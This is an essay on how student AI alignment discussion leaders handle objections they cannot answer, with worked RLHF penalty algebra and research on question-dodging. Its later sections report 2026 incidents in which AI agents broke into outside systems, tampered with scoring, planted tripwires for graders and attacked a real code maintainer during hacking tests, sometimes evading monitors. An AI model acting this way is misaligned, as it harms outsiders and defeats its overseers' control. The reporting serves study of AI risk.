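# When student alignment facilitators cannot answer skeptical objections

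## What student alignment facilitators do and where their knowledge runs out

Student alignment groups are university clubs that study how to make advanced AI systems safe and get them to do what people intend. Most bring in newcomers through an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly discussions about set readings. A facilitator, often a student and not necessarily an expert, leads each discussion. Sooner or later a participant objects to a claim about AI risk or asks a technical question, and the facilitator does not know the answer.

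The groups are fairly new. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which pools the opinions of organisers from 13 of them, puts the worldwide total at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many had split off from groups for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, counts only 37 of the top 100 US universities as having one.

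### How an introductory fellowship runs

MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* (2026) describes an eight-week course for autumn 2026. About ten participants meet weekly with two facilitators, eat dinner together, and have no work to do between meetings. In summer the course moves online, with one facilitator for around six people. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes two-hour meetings at the University of British Columbia (UBC), where six to eight people spent about half the time reading silently and the rest talking. Oxford's group, OAISI (2025), ran a six-week course of two-hour meetings.

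Effective altruism groups have an older version of the format that includes homework. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* defines it as eight weeks, each with 1 to 2.5 hours of material at home and a discussion of 1 to 1.5 hours among four to eight people. Many alignment groups still set homework too, and it often goes undone. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative found that many participants stopped reading or stopped coming, and its organisers are considering a return to reading in the session. In a vote of organisers for *AI Safety University Organizing*, nine favoured reading in the session and two opposed it. Participants who have just read a text can object to what it actually claims, but reading in the session leaves less time to argue about it.

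Most groups borrow their syllabus from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that designs AI safety courses, or from the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook.

A facilitator asks questions, shares out the time and gets participants to test each other's reasoning, whereas a teacher explains the material and vouches for it. In its recruitment notice *Facilitator*, BlueDot Impact seeks people who lead discussion without lecturing, and it counts a preference for lecturing against an applicant. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, a notice for BlueDot's earlier courses, describes two weeks of preparation that cover facilitation skill "rather than AI safety knowledge". McCurdy's *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* describes a similar programme for about 100 facilitators of online effective altruism courses. They took turns leading a mock discussion while colleagues played awkward participants,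 and they could rehearse replies to common criticisms in an optional session.

So a facilitator can do the job properly without having every answer, though participants may not see it that way. Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), an essay about how effective altruism groups put off sceptical students, advises organisers to assume that newcomers find them more authoritative, and harder to criticise, than the organisers themselves feel.

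### The argument participants object to

Objections need a target. The case for catastrophic risk from AI comes in many versions, but the one that introductory courses build up over several weeks has roughly five premises:

1. **Capability.** Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning and research, and may do so soon.
2. **Wrong goals.** Developers do not yet know how to make such a system reliably pursue what they intend. They may reward the wrong thing in training (a failure of outer alignment). They may also reward the right thing and still get a system that has learned some other goal (a failure of inner alignment).
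3. **Power-seeking.** Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. A capable system with the wrong goal will therefore tend to seek both. The usual name for this claim is instrumental convergence.
4. **Failure of control.** People will not reliably notice the problem and correct it in time, partly because a capable system could behave well while it knows that someone is watching.
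5. **Deployment.** Companies and governments will put such systems to wide use anyway, under competitive pressure, so that a failure would harm whole societies.

The conclusion is that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction, unless someone makes one of the premises false. The spring 2026 syllabus in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers its topics in much the same order: AI's current trajectory, outer alignment, inner alignment, threat models, then control and oversight.

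Each premise is a matter of probability, so an objection can weaken the argument without refuting it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An objection that halves confidence in one premise lowers this to about 16%, which is a large drop but still leaves reason to worry. Showing that a premise is false would rule out this route to catastrophe.

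MIT's week on threat models also covers bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of what they used to do. Someone with bad intentions could use a capable AI system to make a weapon even if the system itself does not seek power. Even an excellent objection to the third premise does not address that worry, and a facilitator who knows only one version of the argument may not notice.

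### How much facilitators know

In autumn 2022 the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment ran a joint introductory fellowship. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 groups. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* says in different places that all, nearly all, or all but one of the facilitators had research experience. Any of these would make the team unusually expert. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. An organiser of the new group at the University of Southern California commented that nobody there had comparable research experience.

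MIT AI Alignment still advertises expertise. Its 2026 syllabus refers to "experienced TAs" (teaching assistants) without describing their experience, while its autumn announcement specifies experience in AI safety research.

Programmes that support new groups have set a much lower standard. The University Group Accelerator Program, for effective altruism groups, once required at least one organiser to have spent 25 hours engaging with the movement's ideas. A commenter on Hawking's essay doubted that this was enough for most people to respond to concerns without sounding rote. Someone from the programme replied that 25 hours was a minimum, that staff often wanted more and also screened for quality, and that some very good organisers had come straight from an introductory fellowship.

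That rule is no longer current. The Centre for Effective Altruism merged the programme into its Organizer Support Program in late 2023. For autumn 2026, the Centre says organisers with at least 20 hours' engagement will get the most out of the support, and it screens applicants for familiarity with the ideas and potential to lead difficult discussions. Twenty hours is about one course's worth, since the Centre defines an eight-week fellowship as taking two to four hours a week, or 16 to 32 hours in total.

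None of this binds alignment groups, which the Centre refers to Pathfinder, a selective fellowship for their organisers. Pathfinder offers mentors, funding and workshops on facilitating, but its public description gives no minimum level of knowledge. Founders therefore have to trust their own knowledge enough to lead, usually alone, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative.

BlueDot wants the facilitators of its own courses to know much more than the curriculum covers. But *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, 2026) explains that any student society may run its own sessions using the same curriculum. BlueDot sets no condition on what the society's facilitators know, and it is hard to see how it could enforce one. *I made an AI safety fellowship* describes a weekly group in Christchurch, New Zealand, that used BlueDot's materials. The group had around nine people, mostly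 computer science students, and its organiser reported learning a great deal from teaching it.

Most groups probably cannot be selective about who facilitates. Only one participant from the UBC group's first term wanted to facilitate in the second. The group had nobody to lead a governance course, so it ran a drop-in reading group on policy instead.

### Why questions outrun facilitators

Participants are not always beginners in the relevant subjects. Georgia Tech's group accepted about 58 people for its technical fellowship in autumn 2025, and 40 of them were master's students, PhD students or people outside the university. A physics professor regularly attended the group at the University of Buenos Aires. An undergraduate facilitator may well face a participant who has trained more models and whose doubts about the second premise come from that work.

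Expertise helps, but it covers only part of the syllabus. At UBC, a computer science PhD student who led a separate, more advanced programming course thought his background had helped him a lot in answering questions, though he didn't think facilitators needed to be active researchers. The same student might struggle in an introductory fellowship like MIT's, because nobody is an expert in all of its topics, which range from reward design to tort law and US export controls on chips.

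Course material also changes. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment revised its week on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The summer version added natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A participant who finished in spring and facilitated in summer would have met two topics that were not on the syllabus they studied. It is harder to say how much changes in the middle of a course, since groups publish one syllabus per round, but a participant who follows the news can easily bring in a result newer than the readings.

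Meeting time also limits how fully a group can discuss an objection. The course that Harvard and MIT adapted in 2022 used 90-minute meetings. If five people divide that time equally across five texts, each person gets 90 ÷ (5 × 5) = 3.6 minutes per text. In that time a participant has to state a doubt, hear a reply and say whether the reply answers it. The facilitator's remarks come out of the same 3.6 minutes. At UBC, an hour's discussion among eight people left each person 7.5 minutes for the whole week's reading.

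Real discussions don't divide their time this evenly, and a facilitator can go deeper by covering fewer texts. With one text instead of five, each person has 18 minutes to discuss it. But spending 20 minutes on one participant's objection uses more than a fifth of the meeting, and the other four participants may not care about it.

Facilitators also have little time to prepare. BlueDot pays its facilitators for three hours' preparation before each two-hour discussion. Student organisers are usually volunteers who are also studying for degrees. A member of the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students, commented on Hawking's essay that most leaders of effective altruism groups can spare only several hours a week for all their outreach. He thought this led them to focus on people who already agree, because they lack the time or patience to engage with those who don't. If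 he is right, organisers are least likely to work on the hardest objections.

### What evidence exists

Facilitators sometimes get stuck. BlueDot's older notice presents this as a benefit of the role, because facilitators gain insights by researching questions they could not answer immediately. Those were paid facilitators with relevant work experience, so the problem is not confined to novices. The organisers of another course, AI Safety, Ethics and Society, likewise tell prospective facilitators that participants will bring unexpected views. Participants have also complained, including one from an effective altruism course who commented on Hawking's essay that the discussions had not explained hard questions about choosing charities. None of these accounts shows how common the experience is.

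Groups mostly track attendance, satisfaction and career plans. AI Safety Collab (2025), which helps local groups run courses, reports a 63% completion rate and satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. Georgia Tech's technical groups ended at half their starting size. At Harvard and MIT, about 60 of the original 130 or so participants were still attending when the organisers wrote their update. The organisers suggested that losses were heavier at MIT because of a late start, the lack of an office, fewer friends joining together and a local dislike of reading groups. They didn't mention unanswered objections, but their explanations were guesses, and it is difficult to ask people who have left why they did.

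UBC's survey comes a little closer to measuring beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The mean was 3.41 among 22 responses at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last, with a median of 3.5 both times. Because the responses were anonymous and there were fewer at the end, the small rise could reflect changed minds or the departure of less interested people. In either case, the result cannot show how unanswered questions affected participants.

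The evidence on training has a similar gap. Of 82 facilitators who told McCurdy which part of the main session was most valuable, 80 chose the role-play, so they evidently liked it. But the feedback forms had no question about whether they handled real objections any better afterwards.

A direct study would record discussions in several groups, mark each objection and whether the reply addressed its content, measure what the facilitators knew beforehand, and follow up with participants, including those who left. No such study appears to have been published, though a support programme could have run an unpublished internal evaluation. The closest substitutes include research on how much tutors need to know about their subject and experiments on persuasion, but the people in those studies were not discussing AI risk in a student group.

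## Working out what kind of objection has been raised

A facilitator who cannot answer an objection can still work out what sort of answer it needs. Some objections have a standard answer that takes ten minutes to find. Others divide people who have studied them for years, and a facilitator who promises to bring the answer next week will not be able to keep that promise.

### A sorting procedure

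The sorting takes four steps:

1. Restate the objection, and keep trying until the participant agrees that the restatement is what they meant.
2. Find the premise that the objection denies.
3. Ask what evidence would settle it.
4. Ask who would know.

Suppose a participant objects that a language model only predicts the next word. The facilitator restates this as a claim that such a model could never carry out a long plan, which denies the premise about capability. The participant says no, they meant that a predictor doesn't want anything and so has no reason to seek power, which denies the premise about power-seeking. Evidence that AI agents can finish long tasks would answer the claim about plans but do very little to answer the claim about wants. Without the restatement, the facilitator would have offered that evidence and left the participant's objection largely unanswered.

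Some objections do not dispute any of the five premises. A participant may accept them all and still think that students can do nothing useful about the problem, or may just want to know how something works.

The later steps resemble advice Thomas Kwa gave in a comment on *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an essay about weak arguments in student clubs and similar programmes. Kwa recommended listing an argument's steps in great detail and looking at them sceptically. He also suggested asking someone who knows machine learning whether current systems have the property the argument assumes, and whether to expect it soon. Nobody appears to have tested whether sorting objections this way helps a student group, but the restatement and premise steps take only a minute or two, and the others can wait until after the meeting.

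### A technical question with a known answer

In the week on outer alignment, a participant asks what the penalty term in reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Developers use this method to train a language model to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. The penalty limits how far this training moves the language model from where it started.

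No premise is in dispute here. The participant wants to know how something works, and a few lines of algebra settle it.

Write π for the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward. π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model just before this stage of training. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π_ref. β is a positive number the developers choose.

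The best policy has an exact formula. Let π* = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at π = π*, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

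Suppose the model has only two possible answers. The honest one has reference probability 0.8 and reward 1. The flattering one has reference probability 0.2 and reward 2, because people like flattery. At β = 1, the honest answer has a weight of 0.8·e ≈ 2.17 and the flattering answer has a weight of 0.2·e² ≈ 1.48, so the flattering answer's probability is 1.48/3.65, or about 40%. At β = 0.25, the weights are 0.8·e⁴ ≈ 43.7 and 0.2·e⁸ ≈ 596, and the flattering answer's probability rises to about 93%.

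The model does not flatter all the time, even though flattery always earns more, because the penalty would outweigh the extra reward. At β = 1, constant flattery would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, for a total of 0.39. An unchanged model would score 1.2, and the 40% mixture scores about 1.30.

A participant who follows this far may well ask whether the penalty solves the problem of flattery, and that is an objection, since it denies the premise about wrong goals. The same formula answers it. The flattering answer has the higher reward, so training raises its probability above 20% at every value of β. A large β only keeps the increase small, and it also gets in the way when the reward is right. The last column here swaps the two rewards, so that honesty earns 2 and flattery earns 1:

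| β | Flattering answer, when flattery earns more | Honest answer, when honesty earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 1 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 99.5% |

The penalty reflects how much the developers trust the reward model compared with the model they started from, and it contains no information about which answer is honest.

Developers choose β mostly by trial and error, because real training only approximates this optimum and a real model has an enormous number of possible answers. But anyone who has studied reinforcement learning for language models can confirm the formula, and a facilitator can check the two-answer example with a calculator.

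### An objection that defeats one version of an argument

Introductory accounts of AI risk sometimes run as follows. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise reward, so the trained model wants reward. It could get the most reward by controlling whatever hands it out. A capable model will therefore try to seize that control and stop people from interfering.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner denied that training produces a model that wants reward. Getting a lot of reward does not make a model a "reward optimizer" by his definition. The model must also reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no reward.

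His argument depends on how the training works. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of the kind he discusses, the model makes an attempt and the training program computes a number called the reward. The program then changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes the attempt more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. The model need not receive the reward as an input or have any concept of it, so it is a mistake to assume that any model trained this way wants reward.

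The objection in Turner's essay is a good one, and a facilitator should concede it. But it doesn't refute another version of the argument, in which the problem is inner alignment. If pizza and reward always arrive together in training, a model that wants pizza, a model that wants reward and a model that wants something else that happened to accompany both will all behave identically. Developers who see only the behaviour cannot tell which one they have. The premise about power-seeking covers all of these goals, so this version doesn't require a model that wants reward. Kwa gives Turner's essay as an example of an objection that calls for a slight change to make the argument valid.

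Turner's conclusion also has limits. In 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. These include REINFORCE and PPO, and developers have often used PPO on language models. A model-free system does not plan by predicting the results of its actions. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, does plan. It searches through possible moves and favours those it expects to lead to a win, which is what earns its reward. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement led someone to post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a request for proofs, or failing that experiments, that would show when reward is the target and when it isn't.

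A language model trained with a policy gradient method can have a concept of its own score, even though nothing in the algorithm requires one. It could have learned the concept from its training data, which includes a great deal about how developers train and grade language models.

Evidence that a model cheated does not by itself show why it cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution, but it may have done so because it was pursuing a high score or because training reinforced that way of finishing a task.

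An incident at OpenAI that came to light the same month is closer to what Turner had in mind. Several OpenAI models that had been assigned hacking tasks communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine learning tools. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026), some agents tried to interfere with their scoring. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (2026) reports that others planted hidden tripwires to observe a presumed grader, although they understood that this could end their own runs. OpenAI described much of the behaviour as reward hacking and "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself.

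These agents clearly had a concept of their score and acted on it, which makes it hard to argue that language models never pursue anything like reward. But some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. On those tasks, the agents never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the score, and Turner's definition depends on that choice. An experiment that offered both options and made clear to the model that it could have only one would be better evidence. An evaluation score also differs from the reward used in training, though a model may treat them alike.

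### A dispute among informed people

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A participant who has read the essay might deny all three premises, about capability, control and deployment.

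"AI as Normal Technology" argues that change will be slow by separating three stages: better AI methods, products that use them, and changes in how people and organisations work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

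Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks. A high score on the bar exam shows that a model can recall legal knowledge, which is a small part of a lawyer's job. They give no probabilities and present the essay as a statement of a worldview, without trying to answer every counterargument.

The most direct reply is that the speed limits apply outside the laboratory. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes the opposing view, in which AI systems soon automate most of the work of building better AI systems, the feedback loop quickly produces systems far more capable than any person, and these transform the world shortly afterwards. The loop would run inside AI companies, so it could start without hospitals or law firms adopting anything. Williams thinks this view should not be dismissed, partly because of the expertise and forecasting records of some who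 take it seriously.

Narayanan partly accepts the point. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but denies that any milestone in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised another difficulty in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that the labour market has so far behaved as it would with an ordinary technology, but he worries much more about dangerous abilities, in hacking and biology for example, that even the developers did not expect. In their response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their views on jobs and misuse rest on separate arguments. Slow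 adoption supports their view on jobs. But an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt a new ability, so their view on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies may release, since competitors can match a leading model within months.

A participant who argues that misuse is a minor worry because AI adoption is slow has confused an argument about adoption with one about misuse. The facilitator can point this out without knowing which side is right about either.

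In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise some of their views after the incidents of summer 2026. Their original essay located AI's risks mainly in deployment, and they admit that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies develop and test a model. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

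They still hold much of the rest. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. They also predicted continuity, meaning that trouble would appear gradually enough for society to respond. They count the incidents as support for this prediction, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

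The incidents also fit a gloomier reading, in which companies lost control of some agents despite years of warnings. The third step of the procedure helps little here, because the relevant evidence won't arrive before the next meeting. Evidence that AI research had begun to accelerate sharply without depending on the pace of the outside world would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, while several more years of visible, containable failures would count in their favour. Asking experts doesn't settle the question either, because Narayanan and the people who disagree with him are the experts, and surveys of AI researchers also find wide disagreement.

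### An objection overtaken by events

In December 2025 a participant could fairly object that AI models misbehave only in contrived tests. UK AISI had just reviewed two years of its own research and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025), had seen early signs of autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that two newer Anthropic models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, though it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised a test.

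When a participant calls an experiment "contrived", it helps to restate the objection, because they may mean that the experimenters set out to provoke bad behaviour, that no real person could get hurt, or that the model could detect that it was in a test.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tests models' hacking ability with internet access on and some safety filters off to see the most they can do. In the most serious case, evaluators had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that after its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted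 malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

Nobody designed this test to tempt the model into attacking outsiders, and the maintainer was a real person. It is less clear whether the model could tell, because it described its targets as "personas" who were part of the exercise.

On 23 October the institute published a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines those statements in detail. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection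 to the test. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

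The model often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional, so it is hard to explain the attack as a reasonable mistake. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file that real programmers commonly add to a project when they use Anthropic's coding assistant. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model was probably trying to finish its task.

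Eight models were also run through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did.

The objection that models misbehave *only* in contrived tests is therefore false if "contrived" means that the targets were fictional or that the testers were trying to provoke an attack. Several parts of it survive:

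- The incident happened in a hacking evaluation with safeguards off. The report gives no evidence about other kinds of work, and the attack rates do not show how often a released model would do this in ordinary use. Four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records also came from hacking evaluations without the usual safeguards. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.
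- The follow-up experiments were simulations, and some models noticed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32% is difficult to interpret.
- The wording of the original summary may have contributed. It included terms such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones in their experiments. Mythos 5 attacked anyway.
- Later Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may come from better values or from better detection of tests.
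- Nothing in the report shows a model seeking power for a hidden purpose. The incident supports the premises about wrong goals and failure of control more than the premise about power-seeking.

Monitoring might also have caught the attack in normal use. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. However, Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

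A careful participant could now object that models have attacked outsiders only in hacking tests with the safeguards off. This objection is narrower than the one from 2025, and a facilitator would have to check it against the latest disclosures before answering. OpenAI alone announced six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026.

### How facilitators get the sorting wrong

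Facilitators probably do the most damage when they treat a real dispute as a beginner's mistake. An undergraduate who says that AI will spread slowly, like electricity, may seem not to have considered exponential growth, but they may have read Narayanan and Kapoor, who have considered it at length. Before correcting anyone, a facilitator can look for well-informed people who have heard the standard reply and still hold the objection. One such person is not enough, because almost every position has at least one highly educated defender. If other specialists answer those people at length, the dispute is probably real.

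People also dismiss an objection by pointing to the motive behind it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to the same wish. That may be right, and the paper also gives counterarguments. A facilitator who mentioned only wishful thinking would not have addressed whether AI will spread slowly.

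The opposite error is to treat a question that has an answer as a dispute. When a participant asks about the penalty term, "Experts disagree about that" is a comfortable reply, but it is wrong, and it leaves the participant thinking that nobody understands how companies train these models. A facilitator can also mistake a request for an explanation for an attack, and start defending the case for AI risk to someone who only wanted to know what β was. Restating the question prevents this, and also helps the facilitator notice when a technical question contains an objection. For example, someone who asks whether developers could just make β larger may be denying that wrong goals are a serious problem.

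People misjudge an objection like Turner's when they attend only to the conclusion. A facilitator who sees that the case for AI risk survives may treat the objection as a failure, even though it refuted an argument the group was using. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes how easily people in these groups come to feel that the arguments for AI safety are supposed to be the correct ones. A participant can make the opposite mistake and claim that Turner has refuted AI risk. Writing out both versions of the argument and marking the step he denies will usually correct either mistake.

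Objections about current systems go out of date, as do the replies to them, and a group using old readings may not notice. A facilitator who prepared in spring 2026 might have agreed that no model had attacked a real person unprompted, which was reasonable until that summer. But a facilitator who has just read about Mythos 5 may too quickly treat the whole objection as refuted. The participant might have meant that nobody has seen a model scheme for power in ordinary use, and the October report does not contradict that.

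## Replying in the session: deflecting or admitting ignorance

Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes what can happen when organisers have no good reply. A friend of Hawking's took an effective altruism group's introductory fellowship at another university. In the first session the organisers laid out their basic arguments and encouraged him to criticise them. By his account, they thanked him when he did but gave no satisfying reply. They then built on the claims he had disputed and never returned to his criticism or tried to find an answer. When he later called something "too EA", he meant roughly that it appears to let people choose for themselves while pushing them in one direction.

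The essay gives only the friend's side, second-hand, and the organisers may have believed they had answered him. The course was also about effective altruism, so the disputed claims may have had nothing to do with AI. But an alignment facilitator can easily do the same thing, because there is always another topic to cover and the syllabus rarely leaves time for unexpected objections.

### Forms of deflection

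A facilitator deflects when they move the discussion on without answering an objection and without saying that they haven't answered it. Common ways to do this include:

- Thanking without answering. The facilitator calls the objection a great point and asks the next discussion question.
- Answering an easier question. A participant asks why a system that predicts words would want anything, and the facilitator explains how well AI agents now handle long tasks.
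- Deferring and not returning. The facilitator promises that week five will cover the objection, and then week five passes without anyone mentioning it.
- Appealing to clever people. The facilitator replies that many leading researchers are worried. This is some evidence for the conclusion, but it doesn't show the participant where their reasoning goes wrong, and leading researchers also disagree with one another.

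Facilitators can do any of these in good faith. A facilitator who answers an easier question often believes it is the one the participant asked, and one who defers an objection may sincerely intend to return to it and then forget.

A script can make deflection more tempting. *Running Program Sessions*, a guide for effective altruism facilitators, supplies answers to some of the discussion questions. In the first week, participants consider James Orbinski, who had far more patients than he could treat and had to choose among them. The facilitator asks whether we should therefore set priorities as he did, and the guide's answer is "Yes!" A facilitator who relies on this has little to say to a participant who answers no.

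### Whether anyone notices

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on how listeners react when a speaker answers the wrong question. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute mock political debate online. One politician gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but some viewers heard a question about health care before it and others heard one about illegal drugs. Afterwards, the viewers tried to pick out the question they had heard from four options.

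Among viewers given no special instructions, 88% remembered the health care question, but only 39% remembered the drugs question. Many of the rest thought the question had been about health care. Among viewers told to concentrate on how they felt about the speakers, just 25% remembered the drugs question, which is no better than guessing. The figure was 69% for viewers told to check whether the speakers were answering.

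In the second and third experiments, listeners also rated how much they trusted and liked the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Experiment | What the speaker did | Remembered the question | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (243 people) | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Answered a very different question | 70% | 2.75 |
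| Third (275 people) | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |
| Third | Answered the question haltingly | 84% | 2.78 |

Listeners did not measurably penalise a speaker for answering a similar question instead of the one asked, since the small differences from a real answer could be due to chance. But they did penalise a speaker who strayed too far from the question, and one who gave the right answer with pauses and "um"s, although his words were otherwise identical. A nervous facilitator who struggles through a relevant reply may therefore make a worse impression than one who talks smoothly about something else.

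The listeners in these experiments were watching other people talk, as most participants are when one of them objects. But the objector presumably remembers the objection. A facilitator who answers an easier question well could satisfy everyone except the objector, and might take the group's nods to mean the answer had worked.

In the fourth experiment, keeping the question on the screen during the answer raised the share of viewers who remembered the drugs question from 39% to 88%. A facilitator could get a similar effect by writing the objection on a whiteboard before replying. Rogers and Norton suspect that vague summaries such as "the economy" may make dodging easier, so it would be better to write "a predictor doesn't want anything" than "goals". Nobody appears to have tested this in a student group.

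*The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2020) uses "deflection" more narrowly, to mean answering a question with another question, and reports eight experiments. A summary from HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where Bitterly worked, describes five studies with more than 2,000 participants, who played art dealers selling a painting. The dealers could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection, so they asked whether the buyer did. Buyers who refused to answer paid less than those who told the truth, but the dealers liked and trusted them less. Buyers who instead replied "How much do you want for this piece?" also paid less than the honest buyers, and made a better impression than those who refused.

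The Program on Negotiation's *How to Respond to Questions in Negotiation* describes another version, in which participants read a transcript where the seller asked whether the buyer was familiar with the artist. At first, lying or talking about paintings in other galleries worked better for the buyer than asking "Didn't he pass away recently?", but the question worked better once participants learned that the buyer had been hiding something. They had taken it as a sign of curiosity, and in general they preferred a question on the same subject to an unrelated one.

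This is a poor guide for facilitators. The buyers knew the answer and gained money by concealing it, whereas a facilitator who doesn't know the answer has only that fact to conceal. A sale is also over quickly, while fellowship participants meet for weeks and can look up the answer at home, so they have many more chances to discover that the facilitator avoided the question.

The experiments reveal a risk in asking a participant what they mean. Even if the facilitator sincerely wants to restate the objection, "What do you mean by contrived?" redirects the conversation as a deflection does. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton that most people never returned to their original question after a deflection, even when they had a financial incentive to. A facilitator who asks for clarification therefore has to return to the objection themselves, because the participant may not.

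### What admitting uncertainty costs

Facilitators may deflect because they fear that participants will stop trusting them if they admit they don't know. Research on advice suggests that the effect on trust depends a lot on how they admit it.

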